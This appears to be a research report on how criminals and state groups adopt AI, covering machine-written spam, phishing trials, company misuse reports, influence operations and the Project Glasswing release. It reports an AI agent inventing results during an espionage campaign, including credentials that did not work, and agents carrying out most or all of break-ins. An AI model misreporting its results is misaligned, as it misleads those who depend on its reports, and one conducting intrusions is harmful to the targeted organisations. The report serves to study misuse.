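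Sophos' *AI in the underground* covers forum posts up to April 2026 and describes AI as a prominent topic. Members were selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok accounts and advertising voice bots for fraudulent phone calls. Since January 2026, more of them had been offering to hire or work with specialists who could apply AI for others. Criminals who want to use AI without learning how are therefore starting to look for suppliers. The case histories suggest that much wider use can follow soon after, because packaged services let unskilled buyers use the technology.

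A different Sophos team carried out this third survey, so it is not a strict repeat of the other two. The team published no counts and did not check whether the advertised tools worked. They still thought that only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their methods for deceiving people. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, some established forum members doubted the company's account, and others speculated about what such models could do for them.

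### Measuring machine-written email

An email doesn't come with a record of whether a person or a language model wrote it, so Hao and colleagues had to infer this from the text. Barracuda, a company that filters email for businesses, supplied several hundred thousand unsolicited and malicious messages it had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Hardly any spammer would have used a language model before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so Hao and colleagues could treat earlier messages as human-written and check how often detectors wrongly flagged them. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated themselves.

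An invented example shows how these two checks turn a detector's results into an estimate. Suppose a detector flags 2% of the old human-written emails and 82% of the emails known to come from a model. In a later month it flags 26% of all messages. The share written by models is then:

(26 − 2) / (82 − 2) = 30%

The raw figure of 26% is too low because the machine-written emails the detector misses outnumber the human-written ones it wrongly flags. Hao and colleagues tried three detectors, and all three showed a steady increase in machine-written emails after ChatGPT's release. They took their estimate of 51% from the most precise detector, the one whose positive results were most often right, and they describe the estimate as conservative.

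The main weakness is that the old emails may not reflect how people write spam now. If human spammers have picked up the formal style of chatbots, or moved to subjects that the detector tends to flag, the false alarm rate will have risen unnoticed. In the example, a rise from 2% to 10% would mean the true share was about 22%, not 30%. Only a very large rise could explain most of an estimate of 51%, particularly when three detectors show the same trend.

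The sample is limited to messages that Barracuda caught, mostly addressed to people in countries where English is widely spoken. If machine-written emails get past filters more often than human-written ones, they make up a larger share of all spam than of the sample. Barracuda sells protection against such emails and benefits from alarm about them. But researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago also worked on the study, and its findings about attackers' methods are not especially alarming.

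### Spam first, targeted fraud later

Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* reports that the share of spam written by models grew steadily until early 2024, jumped in March, and has fluctuated since July 2024. Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* reports that machine-written text spread on fraudulent websites at a similar time, between March and August 2024, especially in fake online shops.

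A jump within one month is hard to explain if thousands of spammers each decided independently to use language models. It would be easier to explain if a few very large senders, or the makers of a popular mailing program, adopted them at about that time. The published figures count emails, not senders, so they can't show which explanation is right.

The machine-written share of business email compromise grew much more slowly than that of spam. It spiked at just over 10% in July 2023 and was 14% in April 2025. Fluency is very valuable in this kind of fraud, but these fraudsters send fewer messages than spammers, so a machine that writes thousands of versions saves them less work. Spammers also already had automated systems, in which a language model could replace the part that supplied the text. Detectors may also miss more of the machine-written fraud, because a short message from a supposed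 manager gives them little text to judge.

How long adoption took depends on what share of messages must be written with language models to count as scale. ChatGPT was open to the public from its first day, so the access lag, counted from its release, was close to zero. Spammers had reached a share of one half within 29 months, when business email fraudsters were still far below it. The fraudsters first reached a tenth after about eight months.

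Attackers seem to have used models mainly to improve their English. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Urgency is a standard way to rush victims into a mistake, so this suggests that attackers had kept their old tactics. Hao said the same to Columbia's news service in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025).

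The researchers also found groups of emails that were reworded versions of one message. Barracuda compares this to marketers testing two versions of an advertisement to see which gets more clicks. The rewording alone doesn't show that anyone compared the results. A simpler reason for sending many versions is that a filter that recognises one version may miss another. Spammers misspelled words to evade filters twenty years earlier.

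### What personalised phishing can achieve

Experiments show that language models can do more than tidy up spam. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early trial with 112 volunteers, in which 30–44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a method based on psychology. Heiding (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, reports a later trial with 101 volunteers in which the gap had closed. Fully automated personalized emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts.

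Volunteers in a small trial may behave differently from people at work. The largest test of personalised messages, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), took place at a university that was running awareness training for its 7,741 employees. Some received one of two generic phishing emails, and others received an email that language models had personalised using public information. A researcher wrote 100 more by hand. Anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless page that explained the exercise.

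| Trial | People | Generic email | Model-written email | Human expert's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The university's 3.9% figure is a share of emails delivered, but its 10.0% figure is a share of emails sent, which equals 10.4% of emails delivered.

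More importantly, the personalised and generic emails went to different kinds of employees. Only employees with public information online could get a personalised email, while most of those who got a generic one had none. Czybik and colleagues allowed for this by sending generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees with public information. Their click rates averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across six small groups. Among similar people, then, personalisation seems to have raised clicks by about three-quarters, instead of nearly tripling them. That is still a large effect for an automated system. The effect was weakest for employees with the most public information, so a long public profile didn't make someone an easier target.

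The university had set its spam filter to let the test emails through, so they reached inboxes more easily than a criminal's would. However, employees had received a warning about phishing a week before the test began, which made the attacker's task harder. The result therefore shows only how people react to an email that reaches them. It doesn't account for spam filtering or for anything that might stop the fraud after a click, and an attacker would still need several more steps to get a password or payment.

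### Why criminals haven't all switched

Personalising an email in the university trial cost about three cents, or $30,000 per million messages. That is far too much for a bulk spammer like Storm, whose 2008 pharmacy campaign sold to fewer than one recipient in a million and earned $7.86 per million messages. The economics of bulk spam have changed since then, but not enough to make personalisation profitable at that sales rate.

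At three cents each, a hundred personalised emails written by a language model would cost $3 and bring in about four or five more clicks than generic ones. That is roughly 70 cents per extra click, a trivial sum for a fraudster who hopes to steal thousands of dollars from a company. The researcher took seven minutes to write each email by hand. At $10 an hour, each click would have cost nearly $5 by hand and about 30 cents by machine, although each handwritten email drew more than twice as many clicks on average. Fraudsters who already make money from handwritten messages could therefore use language models to reach many more people, and the work-averse attacker model suggests that they will do so once their present methods stop paying well enough.

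The phishing archive examined in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed little sign of such a change. The paper compared real emails it classed as targeted with emails written by models for the study. The real emails scored 8.6% for personalisation and the model-written ones 75–92%. The archive includes older mail, and some messages from 2023 onwards may have been partly written by AI, so the comparison is a better measure of how much attackers could improve than of what they are doing now.

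Laboratory results like these are a poor basis for predicting when use will become widespread. Hughes and colleagues point out that skilled researchers with good equipment can do many things that never become common in crime. An attacker also has to find targets, get past filters, collect the money and avoid arrest, and a better email helps with only some of these tasks. The trials do give forecasters a useful starting date, because they show that automated personal phishing worked and was cheap by the mid-2020s. Its future spread therefore no longer depends on better models.

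### Many emails and few senders

The forum and email findings conflict much less than they appear to, because they count different things. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, and ten of them run the mailing operations that send half of all spam. If those ten start using language models, half of all spam changes even though 99.9% of members carry on as before. Similarly, the mailing program that Sophos saw someone giving away would take up one forum thread, but its users could send millions of emails.

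Criminals also adopted AI first for bulk spam, which is consistent with the forum posts. Hughes and colleagues found AI being used there for cheap, repetitive work that people had already automated, as spam had been. Both the posts and the emails show much less use in work that depends on skill or care, such as writing malware or impersonating a particular manager.

On CrimeBB, threads about automatically writing articles peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined. Hughes and colleagues think members may have stopped needing to ask about the methods because they had started to work. If so, the low post counts Sophos found are weak evidence that criminals weren't using AI, at least for simple tasks.

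Hughes and colleagues have a better argument from silence about more complex uses. When a new criminal tool works, forum members usually start to sell it, write guides to it and offer help with it. By the end of 2025 they were doing little of this for AI-assisted hacking. The argument is strongest for the ordinary criminals who depend on forums. Professional fraud groups may build their own tools and tell nobody, and Sophos notes that Chinese-language gangs running long investment and romance scams were already using AI frequently by about 2024. States have even less reason to discuss their methods on a forum, and evidence that they use AI comes mostly from AI companies.

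All of these data predate the public release, in 2026, of models that are much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The email data stop in April 2025, the threads that Dupont and colleagues read stop in July, and the CrimeBB sample stops on 10 December. The AI-developed exploit that Google reported in May 2026 went beyond what forum members had credibly claimed to have done. The forum studies are good evidence of a long adoption lag for the models of 2023–2025, but the next models may spread faster. The specialists whom criminals began trying to hire in 2026 may shorten the lag for everyone else.

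### Adoption and harm

If models write half of all spam, it doesn't follow that they have made spam more harmful. The losses from a spam campaign depend on four numbers:

losses = emails sent × share reaching an inbox × share of those readers who pay × average payment

Suppose a spammer sends a million emails, 2% reach an inbox, one in 10,000 of those recipients pays, and the average payment is $500. The campaign has two victims and takes $1,000. If a language model writes half of the emails and nothing else changes, the losses are still $1,000. If the machine-written half also gets past filters twice as often, the campaign has three victims and takes $1,500, although the share of machine-written emails is still 50%.

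Hao and colleagues measured that share but none of the four numbers in the formula. Better grammar and constant rewording probably help some messages get past filters, and may convince some readers, but the study didn't measure how many. A larger share also doesn't always mean more added harm. The 14% of business email compromise messages that models wrote could easily have caused more additional losses than the 51% of spam, because a single successful fraud can cost a company more than thousands of spam victims lose together.

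A full estimate of the harm would also subtract the harm that defenders prevent with the same technology. Email filters now use AI to recognise malicious messages, and researchers could test in future phishing trials with volunteers whether such a filter cancels out the advantage of personalised emails. The university trial couldn't test this because its emails bypassed the filter.

Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, said in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) that nobody needed to worry about machine-written spam so long as it remained text, but he expected cheap voice cloning to make impersonation much more effective. By the following spring, criminals were advertising voice bots on forums that Sophos monitored. The advertisements had favourable reviews, but reviews on criminal forums are not very reliable.

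AI could also lead people who weren't criminals before to commit cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues suggest that its largest effect may eventually come through the labour market, if programmers who lose their jobs turn to fraud. Forum members were already complaining in 2025 that they could no longer find freelance work. Counts of machine-written emails wouldn't include this kind of harm.

Comparing the income of criminals who use AI with that of criminals who don't would give more direct evidence of added harm. Dupont and colleagues cite early figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which suggest that AI tools make online scams considerably larger and more profitable. They caution that this may apply only to a small group of early adopters. Successful gangs can also afford more tools, so a gang's higher income may be the reason it bought AI services rather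 than the result. To find out which, researchers would need to track gangs' income before and after they bought the tools, and compare it with that of similar gangs that hadn't yet bought them.

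## Company misuse reports and influence operations

AI companies can read what their customers type, so their misuse reports describe attackers' work in more detail than forum posts or filtered emails do. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish such reports, which cover fraud, hacking and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion).

### How a case gets into a report

A case starts when a company notices suspicious accounts on its service or receives a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes one investigation that began with a lead from Meta. Investigators look for connected accounts and search the internet for posts that match text the company's model generated. The company bans the accounts, may share its findings with other companies or the authorities, and publishes some cases.

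Many harmful requests look harmless on their own. A fraudster and an honest exporter may both ask for a polite business letter in English. OpenAI (2025) calls this a "gray zone" and looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single requests. A careful attacker who makes only a few ordinary requests may never attract attention.

Investigators also see only the part of an operation that passes through their own company's models. In one of the cases OpenAI published in February 2026, users probably based in China drafted emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had sent them. In another, people running a romance scam from Cambodia used ChatGPT to write daily reports on their victims. The reports suggested that the scam made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI had no other evidence of this income.

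The number of published cases doesn't measure how common misuse is. Suppose 400 operations use language models in one year, and 250 of them use one company's service. The company finds 40 of these and publishes 10. Readers can't work out the total from those 10. If the company publishes 20 cases the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators.

Bans don't necessarily end an operation either. In October 2024, OpenAI first reported on a Russian campaign it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the same operators had returned and were now also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

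### Invented faces

Covert campaigns need photographs for their fake accounts. Operators used to copy pictures of real people, which anyone could trace with a reverse image search. In February 2019 the chip company Nvidia released the code for StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic faces of people who don't exist. Four months later the Associated Press reported that a suspected spy had used such a face on LinkedIn to contact people in Washington politics. In December, ten months after the release, Facebook removed a network of several hundred accounts, run from Vietnam and the United States, that used generated faces as profile pictures.

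About 55 million accounts followed that network's pages, but the generated faces probably did little to attract them. The network had spent millions of dollars on advertising, and generating faces only saved its operators from having to steal photos.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, reported that more than two-thirds of the influence networks it removed in 2022 had accounts with faces that were probably AI-generated. The first known use of the face generator StyleGAN came four months after its release, but it took up to four years for most known networks to use generated faces. Meta could calculate a share because it knew how many networks it had removed in total. AI companies' collections of cases don't include such a total. The share may be lower among influence networks in general, because networks that used StyleGAN faces may have been easier to catch. StyleGAN put the eyes in nearly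 the same place in every picture, which made its faces easy to spot.

### One site before and after

The best measurement of language models' effect on an influence operation comes from an academic study, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025). It examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian campaign. The researchers downloaded nearly everything the site had published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

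Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied its articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From that day on, it used a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original and because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes to them. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. Other notes showed that the model also scored news stories for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which ones to use.

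The date is 294 days after ChatGPT's release and eight months before OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations. The first use that a company reports can therefore come well after the actual first use.

Wack and colleagues compared the site's output before and after the switch. The site had slowed down in the two months beforehand, and measuring from those months could have exaggerated the effect. They therefore used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, and found that daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high. They couldn't rule out that something else, such as the size of the staff, changed at the same time.

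They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects, based partly on a topic diversity score that rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That score measures how many topics a typical article mixes, so a site with 28 articles on 28 different subjects would score zero if each article covered only one. The move to mainstream and foreign-language sources is better evidence of wider coverage, since a model could now translate them or add the slant the operators wanted.

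To test persuasion, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period substantially raised agreement with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. But professional propagandists and partisan writers wrote the older articles, so they were a fairly high standard for automatic rewriting to match.

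The study didn't measure how many people read the site. If the number of articles rises by a factor of 2.4 and the audience stays the same, each article gets fewer readers on average. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. Hundreds of ordinary articles around such a story make its source look like a real newspaper, which may have been the main use of the extra articles. They are also easy to replace, and by March 2024, three months after the BBC exposed DC Weekly, several similar sites had appeared under the names of other American cities.

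### OpenAI's reports from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations on 30 May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It described five campaigns, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. The campaigns had used OpenAI's models to produce articles, comments, translations and biographies of invented people. OpenAI had feared such uses when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. All five campaigns mixed machine-written material with other content. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased volume and improved translation but didn't solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people.

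OpenAI rates these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own community. A Category 3 campaign has reached several communities on several platforms. In Category 4, mainstream media have carried the campaign, and in Category 5, celebrities or other prominent people have amplified it. A Category 6 campaign provokes a policy response or a threat of violence. None of the five campaigns in the first report rated above Category 2.

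The ratings in OpenAI's 2026 reports range much more widely.

| Reported or adopted | Operation | Time since the tool's release | What AI did | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Facebook network with generated faces | 10 months | Profile pictures | 55 million followers of its pages |
| September 2023 | DC Weekly | 10 months | Rewrote and scored articles | Readership unknown |
| May 2024 | Five campaigns | 18 months | Articles, comments, translations | Category 2 at most |
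| February 2026 | Campaigns in Argentina and Africa | 39 months | Articles and comments | Low Category 4 |
| February 2026 | Russian content network | 39 months | Posts in several languages | High Category 3 |
| June 2026 | Two Chinese campaigns | 42 months | Comments and cartoons | Category 1 |
| August 2026 | Russian campaign promoting a think tank | 45 months | Promotional posts | Low Category 3 |
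| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | 46 months | Mostly internal reports | Category 5 |

All the intervals except DC Weekly's end on the date of publication. Those for language models start with ChatGPT's release. The later intervals don't measure how long operators took to adopt the technology, since the operators could have started years earlier and the models improved greatly in the meantime.

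A campaign in a higher category can have a smaller audience than one in a lower category. In February, OpenAI put the African campaign in Category 4 because local news sites had published its articles under the name of an apparently invented academic. The campaign's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. The Russian content network was only in Category 3, although its main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers.

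A user in that network also asked ChatGPT for seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The same model had written both from the same prompt, so OpenAI thought the difference was more likely due to the accounts than to the use of AI. One batch is little evidence, but it fits Nimmo's point about distribution.

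OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two campaigns that got almost no response. In one, people who probably worked for a private Chinese company with government clients posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising their electricity bills. In the other, operators attacked US tariffs and technology policy.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign promoting the International Burke Institute, which publishes a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. ChatGPT wrote social media posts about the institute, but most of the institute's research didn't come from a model. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from work published elsewhere. The posts got few views, while related Telegram channels generally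 had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute rejects the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank, while some researchers it listed say they have no connection with it.

The campaign with the highest rating used AI mostly for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category 5 campaign that OpenAI had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it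 to make fake leaked documents, but that local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of the centre's published research. The rating therefore measures the success of the whole campaign, to which AI may have contributed little.

An Iranian operation described in the same report placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under the names of invented journalists. This is a way around the distribution problem, because the outlets already have readers.

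### From helping hackers to doing the work

In February 2024, about 14 months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft and OpenAI described five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used language models for research, translation and simple programming. OpenAI said its models gave them little beyond what other public tools already offered.

Google reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 after examining how government-backed hackers used its Gemini models. It found such hackers from more than 20 countries, and Iranian groups used Gemini the most. The hackers worked faster with Gemini, but Google saw no new kinds of attack.

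By November 2025, Google had found malicious programs that queried a language model while running. Some were still experiments, but Russian military hackers had used one against Ukraine. That program relied on a Chinese open-weight model hosted by another company, so the model's developer would have had no account to ban.

Later that month Anthropic reported a more advanced case. In mid-September it had detected a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. An agent is a model that can use software tools and choose its own next step. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign. A small number of the break-in attempts succeeded. Anthropic had released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, so the attackers took at most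 seven months to adopt it.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an operation from a year later in which a group of AI agents did everything from finding flaws to breaking in. It targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts believe it was the first attack with no human involvement at any stage. It left plenty of traces for investigators, but the analysts expect more such attacks because these systems are easy to use and extend.

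In 2024 hackers asked a model questions and carried out each step of an attack themselves. With an agent, a hacker chooses the target and the agent carries out the successive steps. Each target takes less work, so one person can attack many more of them. Agents may also make weaker groups more capable. In September 2026 Google warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a nation state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

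These dates all mark the first known use by one or a few groups. Otto reports that Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year and eight per month in 2025. The increase could be an early sign of large-scale use of AI, but it covers only one month, and the count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

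### The dispute over the espionage case

Many security specialists doubted that Anthropic's 2025 case was as important as the company suggested. The researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that the report had no technical traces of the attack, such as IP addresses or file hashes, that defenders could use to check the account or search their own networks. He also thought the techniques were standard ones that existing products could detect. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, found it hard to believe that attackers were getting so much more out of the models than other users, who faced refusals and mistakes.

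The figure of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. Suppose an agent carries out 95 routine steps while a person makes five decisions, including which organisation to attack and which data to steal. The agent does 95% of the steps, but the attack may still depend mainly on the person. Hackers have automated routine steps for decades, so a high share needn't mean the attackers could do anything new.

Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its findings, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic first said the attack involved thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. Critics said that a company selling AI for cyber defence benefits from alarming stories about AI attacks.

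Anthropic, however, had the attackers' full conversations with its model, which no outsider had. Its admission that Claude invented results also doesn't look like advertising. Google's November 2026 report makes it much more plausible that agents could already do most of the work in a break-in a year earlier, but it can't confirm Anthropic's percentages or victim count. The espionage case is fairly good evidence of when attackers began to use agents, but weak evidence of how much the agents added to what a skilled group could already do.

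### Why reported impact is low

One explanation for the modest results in most company reports is that attackers mainly use AI to do ordinary work faster. The cases include a lot of translation, editing and paperwork, and Hughes and colleagues found much the same on criminal forums. In another fraud from OpenAI's February report, scammers posing as lawyers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims. On this view, AI helps with tasks that weren't holding the attackers back. For example, a propagandist who lacks an audience gains little from writing twice as many posts.

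The other explanation is that companies mainly see the less capable attackers. They miss groups that run open-weight models themselves, and careless users of commercial services are easier to catch than careful ones. Some operators in the February report told ChatGPT to hide signs of machine writing, and others who did this more successfully may not appear in any report.

A user connected with Chinese law enforcement gave OpenAI a rare look at activity outside its service. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to edit a progress report that clearly described the same campaign. The refusal apparently delayed the operators by no more than about two weeks.

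The user's other reports described a much larger organisation, with 300 people working on such operations in one province and similar teams elsewhere. The reports also mentioned trials of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI found matching activity online for some of these claims but couldn't verify them all. If the user had written the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have learned nothing about the organisation.

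Yet this hidden activity doesn't seem to have reached many people either. The most popular video that OpenAI found from the campaign against Takaichi had four views, and the most popular image on one art-sharing site had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. In another update, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments. That is less than 0.3%, even though the unit had an incentive to make its results look good. The effect on individual dissidents, which view counts don't measure, may have been much more serious. The reports described threats and harassment that had driven some to give up their activity.

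Social media companies can also measure a post's audience without knowing who or what wrote it. In 2023 Meta called Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that had experimented with AI, the most persistent Russian operation it had seen since 2017. But Meta saw little sign that real users were spreading the campaign's fake news sites, CyberScoop reported. The low impact of discovered influence operations is therefore not just an impression created by AI companies' limited view of them.

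The same argument doesn't work for hacking. Spies try to keep their victims unaware, and there is no public count of the documents they take. An AI company may see an agent's requests without learning whether the stolen data was valuable. Bengio and colleagues also rely on AI companies' own security analyses for their finding that state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations, so their review can't correct for what those companies miss.

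Researchers could reduce this bias by starting from incidents instead of AI accounts. They could take a random sample of break-ins that investigators had already examined and check each one for signs of AI use, including open-weight models. Some attacks would leave no such signs, but the sample would have a known total, as Meta's count of networks with generated faces did. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a step in this direction. It covers misuse of other developers' models as well as Gemini, and the evidence for the fully automated attack included code and victims' data from a server the attackers had used.

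## A staged release observed: Project Glasswing

Misuse reports rarely show when attackers first got a tool, but the date when a group of defenders got Claude Mythos Preview is public, and outsiders have counted what happened next. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected organisations and not to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. All were to use the model for defence, mainly by searching their own code and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

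Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said in the same post that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In October it moved the Glasswing members into a system of three access tiers for vetted security professionals.

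The first partners therefore had a head start of roughly three months, and the organisations that joined in June had one week. In practice, their advantage lasted longer if Fable 5's safeguards stopped ordinary users from using its hacking abilities.

### How far ahead the model was

Mosk collects several outside tests that compare Mythos Preview with the public models of the time.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Public models |
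|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 22 | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ExploitBench, score for developing working exploits | 57.2 | 40.7 (GPT-5.5), 38.1 (Claude Opus 4.8), 21.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| ExploitGym, working exploits for 898 real flaws | 157 | 120 (GPT-5.5) |

The UK's AI Security Institute ran the simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so those two tests aren't entirely independent of Anthropic, but a US government testing body uses ExploitBench in its own assessments.

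All three tests measure the ability to attack, but Glasswing's partners mostly needed help finding flaws. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Mozilla's experience shows why that gain is hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mythos Preview later found 271. But as Pesoli and colleagues point out, Mozilla ran Mythos inside an automated system that generated tests, removed duplicates and tracked each repair. Some of the increase may be due to that system and to more searching.

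### Thirteen firms and two comparison groups

Mosk measured what early access did for the defenders, using 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 have CVE entries, and those 720 appear only in China's national database. The 13 "Glasswing firms" the study follows are the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May.

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses other firms to estimate what would have happened without access. Suppose the Glasswing firms disclosed 100 flaws a month before the launch and 240 after it, while the comparison firms went from 50 to 60. The comparison firms' disclosures rose by 20%, so the method assumes that the Glasswing firms would have reached 120 without access. It attributes the rest of the rise, from 120 to 240, to the new model, giving an estimate that access doubled disclosures. The two groups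 can be very different in size, but the estimate is valid only if their disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate without the programme.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join. A second group has 26 large firms from elsewhere, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Some of them may have joined in June, so that comparison ends in May.

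| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (not significant) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
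| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The study's firmest result is the increase in disclosures, about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. The rise was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. It doesn't seem to come from firms publishing a backlog of old reports, because the median wait between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Firms reserve the number when they accept or confirm a flaw.

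The 120% estimate is based on only 13 firms, and Microsoft and Google published about two-thirds of the group's flaws between June and September. But the estimate gives each firm equal weight, and disclosures still doubled when Google was left out. A test based only on the differences among the 13 firms also suggests that the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Using a method that gives large firms more weight, Mosk estimated that disclosures roughly tripled.

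Chinese disclosure rules are a more serious concern. Companies there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. These rules date from 2021, so they can't by themselves explain a change in 2026, but stricter enforcement could have reduced Chinese disclosures just as the programme began. Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, the number of flaws that Chinese firms published themselves rose from 46 to 62 per month, and the share published through independent channels hardly changed. However, public data would not include flaws that the authorities kept secret.

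It is harder to tell how much of the rise is due to Mythos Preview itself. Chinese firms also couldn't use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so that model may explain part of the rise. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting in February, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63%. That estimate may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos in March, which the calculation counts as part of the earlier change. From June, the comparison also includes any help the Glasswing firms got from Fable 5.

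The 40% increase compared with large non-Chinese firms could be too low for two reasons. First, the comparison ends after two months, and the increase compared with Chinese firms was also smaller at first. Second, some of the comparison firms also had the model, so the difference between the groups would understate its effect. Cloudflare is one of the 26 comparison firms, but Anthropic's May update cites it as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

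A count of public flaws can miss those a company finds in services on its own computers, because the company can repair them there and its customers have nothing to install. Cloudflare, for example, disclosed no flaws in April and May in Mosk's data.

### Outside researchers move elsewhere

Large software companies pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws. If a company's own staff can find flaws with AI, outsiders have fewer left to find. To see how outsiders reacted, Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms who had received credit for at least one flaw published in 2024.

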